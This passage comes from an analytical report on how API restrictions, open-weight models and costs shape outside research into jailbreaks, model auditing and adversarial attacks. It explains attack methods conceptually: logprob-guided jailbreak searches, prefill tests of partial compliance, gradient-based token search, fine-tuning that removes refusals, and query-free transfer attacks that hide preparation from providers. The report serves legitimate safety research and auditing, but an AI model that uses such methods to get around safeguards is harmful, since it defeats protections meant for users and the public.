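| Log probabilities | Not on GPT-6 Astra; up to 20 per position on models that support them | Not offered in early 2024 | Not on Gemini 3 models |
| Logit bias | Depends on the model | Not offered in early 2024 | — |
| Scores for supplied text | Not listed for the chat API | Not offered in early 2024 | Not on Gemini 3 models |
| Prefilled answers | Not listed for the chat API | Not on Claude 4.6 or later | — |
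| Visible reasoning | Summary option | Encrypted blocks | Some reasoning text, plus an unreadable signature |
| Fine-tuning | Changelog lists no model newer than the GPT-4.1 family (added April and May 2025) | — | — |

**Log probabilities** let researchers measure a model's confidence, see how close it is to refusing, and guide attacks. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra launched in September without them, and the November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra does not mention their return. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older chat interface, still lists the setting for requesting them and allows up to 20 per position, four times as many as in early 2024. But support varies by model and is most likely in older models that do not reason. In early October 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date, while GPT-4 and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo were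 due to shut down on 23 October.

The extraction attack may not be the reason for these gaps. According to a user's post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models have lacked log probabilities since the first one, o1-preview. OpenAI may have had product or technical reasons as well as security ones.

Google reversed its position on log probabilities within a year. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's cloud service in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, writing, "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." In 2026, a developer called J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that log probabilities still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but were missing from the new models, and asked whether this was a bug. According to a reply on Google's forum, the change was intended and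 3.X models no longer return log probabilities.

Anthropic had less to withdraw because its API offered neither log probabilities nor logit bias when Sitawarin and colleagues compared the companies in early 2024. Cohere's API returned log probabilities for the entire vocabulary at the time.

**Logit bias** lets researchers force a one-word answer, which costs little and is easy to grade, or examine words the model would rarely choose. OpenAI still lists it for the chat interface, but an August 2025 copy of Microsoft's guide to OpenAI's models listed logit bias, log probabilities and temperature among the settings that reasoning models did not support.

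Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and researchers often set it to zero to make replies easier to reproduce. GPT-6 Astra does not allow this. OpenAI has also deprecated the "seed" setting, which was meant to make repeated requests return the same result. Without these controls, researchers repeating an experiment need more queries to tell a real difference from random variation.

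**Scores for supplied text** show the probability a model assigns to a passage it did not generate. A researcher could submit a page from a book or a question from a test and look for signs that the model had memorized it, without needing the model to generate the text. OpenAI once offered these scores to customers who requested log probabilities together with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt with the reply. In 2023 it blocked that combination, though customers could still use either one alone.

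**Prefilled answers** let a customer write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Researchers could use them to test whether a model that has apparently begun to comply will stop itself, or to get a one-word answer with no introduction. A one-word answer would also cut the price of a short Opus 5.5 query from 1.4 cents to 0.4 cents.

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to customers to enforce a format or keep Claude in character, though it did not work with extended reasoning. The software company Agno reported in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. These models return an error if a request ends with a partial reply, according to Anthropic's API reference. Customers can often specify a format in other ways, but these do not replace the experiment on partial compliance.

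Visible reasoning can show why an attack failed, for example whether the model recognized a trick or misunderstood the request. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer sends back in the next turn but cannot read. If 4,500 of the 5,000 output tokens in a long Opus 5.5 reply are reasoning, the researcher pays 9 cents for text they cannot read. OpenAI's settings include an option for a summary of the reasoning. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a label for the parts of a response that are reasoning, and an opaque signature that lets the model reuse that reasoning.

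Encryption also makes some experiments harder to control. A researcher may want to change one earlier message and see how the model's next answer differs. For some accounts and models, Anthropic's API returns an error if anything before a thinking block has changed. The researcher can avoid the error by dropping the block, but the model then answers without its earlier reasoning, so the experiment has changed both the message and the reasoning available to the model.

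**Fine-tuning** lets researchers study how further training affects a model. Qi and colleagues used it to show that harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training. OpenAI's changelog lists new fine-tuning options for the GPT-4.1 family in June 2025, but none for a newer model up to late November 2026. Researchers therefore can't use the price of a 20-cent training job to estimate what the same test would cost on GPT-6. If OpenAI does not sell fine-tuning for that model, outsiders cannot run the test.

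Some API changes have given customers more information. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering moderation scores with ordinary replies, rating both the prompt and the answer for harmful content. These scores may help with grading, but they come from a separate moderation model, so they do not show how close the main model came to refusing.

### What do restrictions protect?

A model's size and design are trade secrets, and an attacker can use log probabilities to learn part of them for a few hundred dollars. A developer that has spent heavily on training has a legitimate interest in preventing this. Restricting log probabilities also removes the most efficient signal for automated jailbreak searches, which criminals can use as easily as professors can.

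Scores can also leak information about a user's input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's highest scores to predict details of the input that the question had not asked about. The predictions were less accurate when the classifiers had only what a standard API would show, but they were still better than chance with as few as 100 data points and the top 20 scores, the number OpenAI's chat interface allows. A company that shares its model's scores with a partner could therefore reveal details of users' inputs without intending to.

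These are good reasons to limit scores, but they don't all require the same limit. Forbidding customers to combine log probabilities with logit bias would make the extraction attack about ten times more expensive, and researchers could still measure how close a model was to refusing. Removing log probabilities entirely takes away that measurement, and it doesn't stop a competitor from training an imitation on the model's ordinary text replies.

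Companies also may not be able to hide the scores completely. Carlini and colleagues point out that customers want the scores and that attackers may be able to infer them from other settings, including temperature. The forum posts from disappointed Gemini users support the first point. OpenAI has closed one of the indirect routes by fixing the temperature on GPT-6 Astra, but this also makes experiments harder to repeat.

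### What do auditors lose?

Auditors often want to measure small, unannounced changes in a model. Finlayson and colleagues' signature method could detect some of these changes, but it depended on log probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not return. Auditors can still send the same requests many times before and after a suspected update and compare the refusal rates. At Astra's price of 3.5 cents per query, detecting a rise from 50% to 55% on one request would cost about $112, and doing the same for 100 requests would cost about $11,200.

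Tests of where a model came from face a similar problem. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) presents a way to show that someone has built a product on another developer's open-weight model. Language models tend to memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. If the suspect model assigns higher probability to later examples from the original model's training run than to earlier ones, it probably derives from that model.

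The Stanford team tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million. The test works most directly when the suspect service returns token probabilities. If the service returns only text, the auditor first has to estimate them from repeated replies. Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 replies, and a single passage contains many tokens. Because the test averages over many passages, it can tolerate rougher estimates, but it is still much more expensive than when the service returns probabilities.

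Sudden withdrawals disrupt studies already under way. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that log probabilities had worked on two Gemini preview models until that day, when requests for them began to produce errors. A group halfway through its measurements would have had to change its method or move to an older model. Other groups could not later have repeated the finished study on the same models.

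The developer's own staff can still see every score, so these restrictions increase their advantage over outside researchers. As a compromise, the developer could return scores only to approved researchers. This would preserve more auditing work while keeping the scores from most attackers, but it would also give the developer more control over who audits it.

Studies that need only text can continue much as before. PAIR, Young's replication and FAR.AI's leaderboard all judged attacks by the model's replies, and AISI's 2026 attack on Anthropic's classifiers used only yes-or-no feedback. Large effects are also cheap to detect from text. If a jailbreak raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, about 90 trials of each version are enough, and the comparison costs about $2.50. A $1,000 grant of API credits would pay for nearly 400 such comparisons, but only 22 able to detect a rise from 50% to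 55%.

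## Do open-weight models make attacks on closed models unnecessary?

A researcher who needs the kind of scores that GPT-6 Astra withholds can download an open-weight model and read all of that model's scores. The developer can't retire that copy, restrict its outputs or ban its user. If open-weight models are nearly as capable as closed ones, a university might do better to study them instead.

### How far behind are they?

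The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a typical case. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, between GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). OpenAI and Google had released those two models within a week of each other the previous November, so Kimi was about five months behind. The scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, which starts at 155.

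The lag can be longer for hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also did little to improve the open models' performance during testing, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

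CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible because a lag in months measures how long ago closed models reached the same level, not how much they have improved since. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's next model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models as well.

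Estimates from late 2026 differ on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. In early December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could widen to nine months, partly because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips.

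Part of the disagreement comes from timing. The lag is shortest when a strong open-weight model appears, and it grows until the next one. On 1 September, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the gap on Epoch AI's index was five points, compared with the average of eight. The choice of test matters too. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the lag could be closer to eight months than Epoch AI's four. But the post also warns that some companies that host open-weight models run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

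Open-weight models' lag of three to nine months rules out few research questions. Kimi K2.6 scored about 26 points higher than the first version of GPT-4, and the best-known attacks of 2023 and 2024 were on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker still. Researchers have good reason to insist on a closed model for its capability only when they are asking about the newest abilities, for example how much a jailbreak of the best hacking model would help a criminal.

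### What do the weights add?

The gradient is the most valuable thing open weights add for attack research. Suppose a researcher wants to change one token in a 20-token string, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are about 2 million possible changes, and trying them all through an API at 1.4 cents each would cost $28,000.

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, its embedding **e**. Let *L* measure how far the model is from producing the output the researcher wants. The gradient ∇*L* at one position in the string then gives an estimate for every possible replacement there:

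change in *L* ≈ (**e**_new − **e**_old) · ∇*L*

One forward and backward pass through the model gives the gradient at all 20 positions, and simple arithmetic then gives the 2 million estimates. These estimates are rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token can be a large change. GCG, the white-box method described earlier, therefore still runs the model on 512 candidates at every step.

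A researcher with the weights can also measure what happens inside the model. When a model answers a harmful request, the text alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. A probe on the activations, like the one Anthropic built for Claude, can help distinguish these two cases, and anyone can build one for an open-weight model.

Experiments on open-weight models are also easier to repeat. AISI points out that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A researcher running a downloaded model can set the temperature to zero and keep the same software and hardware for years. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), users of Claude Fable 5.2 can't turn off its reasoning, and Anthropic tells them to leave out the temperature setting.

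The researcher can also compare an open-weight model with and without its safeguards, because further training removes most refusals. Outsiders cannot make this comparison on Fable. No company monitors the researcher's queries or can close their account. The main argument against releasing the weights of dangerous models is that criminals get the same freedom and nobody can take it back.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the training-data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. To check whether such a model has memorized its training text, researchers therefore need a large text collection to search, as did the team that extracted text from ChatGPT. Older research models such as Pythia have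 public training data but are much less capable.

### What does it cost to run one?

The first constraint is memory:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Some of the largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory. The remaining 128 GB has to hold the working memory for every conversation in progress and the intermediate results needed to compute a gradient. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone require two such machines. Retraining every weight takes far more memory because each weight needs its own gradient, and at two bytes each, the gradients add another 2,000 GB.

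Eight H100s, the most that academics in the 2024 survey typically had, hold 640 GB. A trillion-parameter model would fit only if its weights were compressed to about half a byte each, which can change how the model behaves. An eight-chip machine may therefore be large enough to chat with the model but too small for much of the white-box work that researchers downloaded it to do.

Smaller models avoid the problem but are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Google's Gemma 4 31B needs 31 GB at one byte per parameter, leaving about 110 GB free on a single H200. For a group with one good GPU, the practical lag is therefore closer to a year than to four months.

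A group without the hardware can rent it. The five-day *AgenticRed* run cost $500 to $1,000 for three GPUs, which works out to about $1.40 to $2.75 per GPU-hour. At the upper price, eight GPUs cost $22 an hour, $3,696 a week or $15,840 for a 30-day month. H200s may cost more than the chips in that study, in which case the amounts below would rise in proportion.

Rental is cheaper than a closed model's API if the machine answers enough queries:

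break-even queries per hour = hourly rental ÷ API price per query

The table again uses the short query of 1,000 input and 500 output tokens. The prices for Fable, Neon and the two GPT models are the November list prices that TecAdmin collected.

| Closed model | Price per query | Break-even queries per hour | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.028 | 786 | 109 |
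| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.014 | 1,571 | 218 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $0.0105 | 2,095 | 291 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.007 | 3,143 | 437 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.00035 | 62,857 | 8,730 |

A large model may generate only a few dozen tokens per second when it answers one request at a time, but hundreds or thousands in total when it handles many requests together. A study that sends its queries in large batches could therefore cost less than querying the flagship models, while a search in which each query depends on the last answer probably could not. Idle time also raises the cost per query. If the machine works for only a quarter of the rented hours, it has to answer four times as many queries in each working hour to keep the same cost per query.

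Renting saves no money on small studies. A study with 5,000 queries costs $70 on Opus 5.5. The same $70 would rent the machine for about three hours, which a student could easily spend loading the model and fixing the software.

Many companies also host open-weight models and charge by the token, and their prices are hard to match on a rented machine. AISI compared the cost of one long hacking test that used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, the test cost about $85 on Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The rented machine would have to process about 13,000 tokens per second to match the GLM price and more than 500,000 to match DeepSeek's.

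But hosted access lacks most of the benefits of having the weights. The researcher gets text and perhaps some log probabilities, but no gradients, activations, or control over the software. The host may also restrict jailbreak tests, as OpenRouter does, or compress the model to save money. Unlike with a closed service, though, the researcher can find the same weights elsewhere if the host withdraws the model, or check against them if the host seems to have altered it.

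Hosted access is by far the cheapest way to test prompts. Renting a machine is worthwhile when researchers need access to the model's internals, and a smaller model on one GPU, at $2.75 an hour, is often enough for that.

### Do attacks carry over to closed models?

An attack developed on an open-weight model is evidence about a closed model only if it also works on the closed model. Researchers have tested whether attacks transfer in this way since Papernot's team fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google in 2016. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran nearly the same method with and without queries to the target model, which makes their comparison unusually direct.

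The two researchers, at Washington State University, alter photographs so slightly that a person sees almost no difference, but an AI model describes something else. In one example, three commercial models described a picture of a panda as a dog. The method first finds which parts of a picture matter most to a model by covering one small square at a time with gray and asking the model three questions about each result. With 40 squares and one question about the unaltered picture, this takes 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries. A second stage uses the resulting map to decide where to change the pixels. This stage needs gradients, so it runs on eight open image-recognition models and does not use the commercial model.

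One version of the attack sends the 121 queries to the commercial model it targets. The other sends them to Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model on the researchers' own computer, and sends nothing to the target until the final test. The researchers ran each version on 100 pictures per target. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Target | 121 queries to the target | No queries to the target | API cost of the 121 queries |
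|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% (91.5–99.0) | 93% (86.3–96.6) | $0.154 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% (76.7–90.7) | 81% (72.2–87.5) | $0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (60.4–78.1) | 64% (54.2–72.7) | $0.213 |

Querying the target raised the success rate by four to six percentage points, but the intervals overlap on all three models. Across the three models combined, the success rate was 84.0% with queries to the target and 79.3% without. If the 600 results were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The true benefit of querying the target could be zero or somewhat larger than the measured difference.

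Having a map mattered far more than which model supplied it. The attack on Claude succeeded 19% of the time without a map and 64% of the time with the map from Qwen3-VL. That increase is nearly nine-tenths of the improvement the researchers got by querying Claude directly. GPT-5 was so easy to fool that an older method with no map succeeded 96% of the time.

Avoiding the API saved very little money. For 100 pictures, the local version took about 15 GPU-hours, of which roughly 10.6 went to changing the pixels and 4.6 to queries. At $2.75 an hour, the local queries cost about $13, compared with $15 to $21 for queries to the target through the API. Both versions need the GPU to change the pixels, so the totals come to about $42 for the local version and $44 to $50 for the API version. The main benefit of working locally is that the provider sees none of the preparation. A researcher still has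 to send the finished pictures to the closed model to learn whether they work, but the whole evaluation, including grading, cost under 2 cents per picture.

Some of the success rates depend on a lenient standard. An attack counted as successful if a description of the altered picture scored at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to a description of the picture it was meant to resemble. People who checked 300 of the results mostly agreed with this standard. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold to 0.5, the success rate of the version that queries the target fell to 69% on GPT-5, 59% on Gemini and 31% on Claude. The rate also fell to 5% on Claude when they halved the largest permitted change to a pixel.

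### Why jailbreaks may transfer less well

These results concern wrong descriptions of harmless pictures, and jailbreaks will probably behave differently. Models from different companies learn to recognize objects from similar photographs, so they may share the same blind spots, but each company trains its model to refuse in its own way. The attack that made a model describe a panda as a dog had no safeguard to get past, while a request about weapons may have to get past a classifier that exists only on the company's servers. An attacker can also change a picture by tiny amounts in thousands of places, whereas the smallest change to a text is a different token.

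The available evidence on whether jailbreaks transfer between models is mixed. Prompts that the *AutoRISE* agent developed against GPT-5.4 kept about 70% of their success rate on GPT-5.2, which comes from the same company. But jailbreaks can fail completely on another company's model. Most of FAR.AI's hand-built candidates worked on Grok 4.5, while none worked on Claude Fable 5.

How much a local model can save depends on the transfer rate, the share of attacks developed on it that also work on the closed model. If each candidate takes 40 queries to test, a transfer rate of 10% means about 400 queries to the closed service for each success. A rate of 0.3% means more than 13,000, and the provider may flag many of them.

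Open-weight models might be better stand-ins for closed models if their developers trained them on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, though several deny it. A model trained on Claude's answers could plausibly have picked up some of Claude's weaknesses. However, American companies are making distillation harder, so any resemblance may fade.

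### Which questions need the closed service?

Many questions about attacks concern language models in general, so the choice of model matters little, but some concern a particular product. AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model, so a downloaded model comes without them.

| Question | Better target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model recognize a harmful request that it answers anyway? | Open-weight model | The answer is in the activations |
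| Does reasoning make a model harder to attack? | Open-weight model | The researcher can change that setting and keep everything else the same |
| Does harmless fine-tuning weaken safety training? | Open-weight model | OpenAI's list of changes shows no fine-tuning for its newest models |
| Does a company's classifier stop a certain attack? | Closed service | The classifier is not public |
| How soon does the company notice an attack? | Closed service, with permission | Only the company sees the account's traffic |
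| Did the model change last month? | Closed service | A downloaded copy stays the same |
| Can an ordinary customer get a dangerous answer today? | Closed service | The answer depends on all the safeguards together |

For the cases in the middle of this table, a university can partly substitute a small imitation of the service, built from an open-weight model behind an open-weight classifier. Researchers could change each layer in turn and test how an attack behaves when one layer catches what another misses. But they would have to guess the company's thresholds and training examples. The result would show that this kind of defense can fail, and the company could reply, perhaps correctly, that its own version does not.

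The last question in the table also depends on what criminals can get elsewhere. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Someone who wants that kind of help doesn't need to jailbreak Claude. AISI also found that its tests of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied after a few repeated attempts.

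A jailbreak of a closed model therefore adds most to the danger in the months before an open-weight model reaches the same level. AISI treats this period as time for defenders to prepare. It also limits how long researchers have to demonstrate a new danger. If a group spends six months on an attack and the open-weight lag is also six months, the public may be able to download a model as capable as the original target by the time the paper appears. The paper can still teach readers about the defense, but it is less useful for showing what a criminal could newly do.

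This deadline assumes that companies keep releasing their weights. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and the French company Mistral has published those of Mistral Large 4. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but it sells its new Qwen4-Max only through an API. If the releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind each month.

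Using both kinds of model is often the cheapest design. A group can look for an effect on an open-weight model, where it can see why the attack works, and then spend a few dozen or a few hundred queries testing whether the effect also occurs on a closed one. This keeps the closed model's bill small and reduces the risk to the group's account. If the attack fails on the closed model, the group can learn from the failure by comparing it with the working example on the open-weight model.

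### Is another jailbreak worth a paper?

Javier Rando, a co-author of the 2025 follow-up to the attack on ChatGPT's training data, argues in his essay *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* that many jailbreak papers teach the field very little. He compares the subject to a contest in which each group tries to beat the last one's score. It is already well known that people can make language models ignore their safety training, so another method with a slightly higher success rate adds little, and the developer may block it within weeks. He would prefer work that finds new kinds of weakness or explains the known ones.

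In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr warn more broadly that another decade of work could produce little real progress. Researchers spent a decade on image classifiers and made slow progress even on the simplest version of the problem, in which an attacker may change each pixel by a small fixed amount and wins if the label changes. The problem is harder to define for language models, because an attacker can write anything and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Carlini and Tramèr wrote several of the most influential attack papers themselves, so the criticism comes from within the field.

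Open-weight models strengthen the objection in one respect. A paper that shows only that someone can get around a model's refusals could have used a downloaded model, where refusals are already known to be easy to remove.

The best argument for still attacking closed models is that companies make specific claims about their safeguards, and outsiders should check them. Özcan and colleagues found large differences between developers' safety practices. Meta, for example, released its most advanced models at the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow such frameworks or whether the frameworks work. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues on 12 published defenses also support outside testing, since most of those defenses had done very well in their designers' own tests.

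This is a good defense of a jailbreak paper whose test could prove a published claim wrong, even if the method is old, but it doesn't justify a paper whose only result is that a new method scores higher against models that were already easy to break.

Testing a company's claim about its closed model can be very cheap. Anthropic said that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique found at Amazon in over 99% of cases. If so, 300 attempts should produce fewer than three successes on average. Ten or more would be strong evidence against the claim, because that would happen by chance in only about one in 900 such tests. At Fable 5.2's list price, 300 short queries cost $8.40. But an outsider would first have to know the technique, and might lose their account before finishing. Testing an open-weight model can't replace this test, because only Anthropic runs the classifier.
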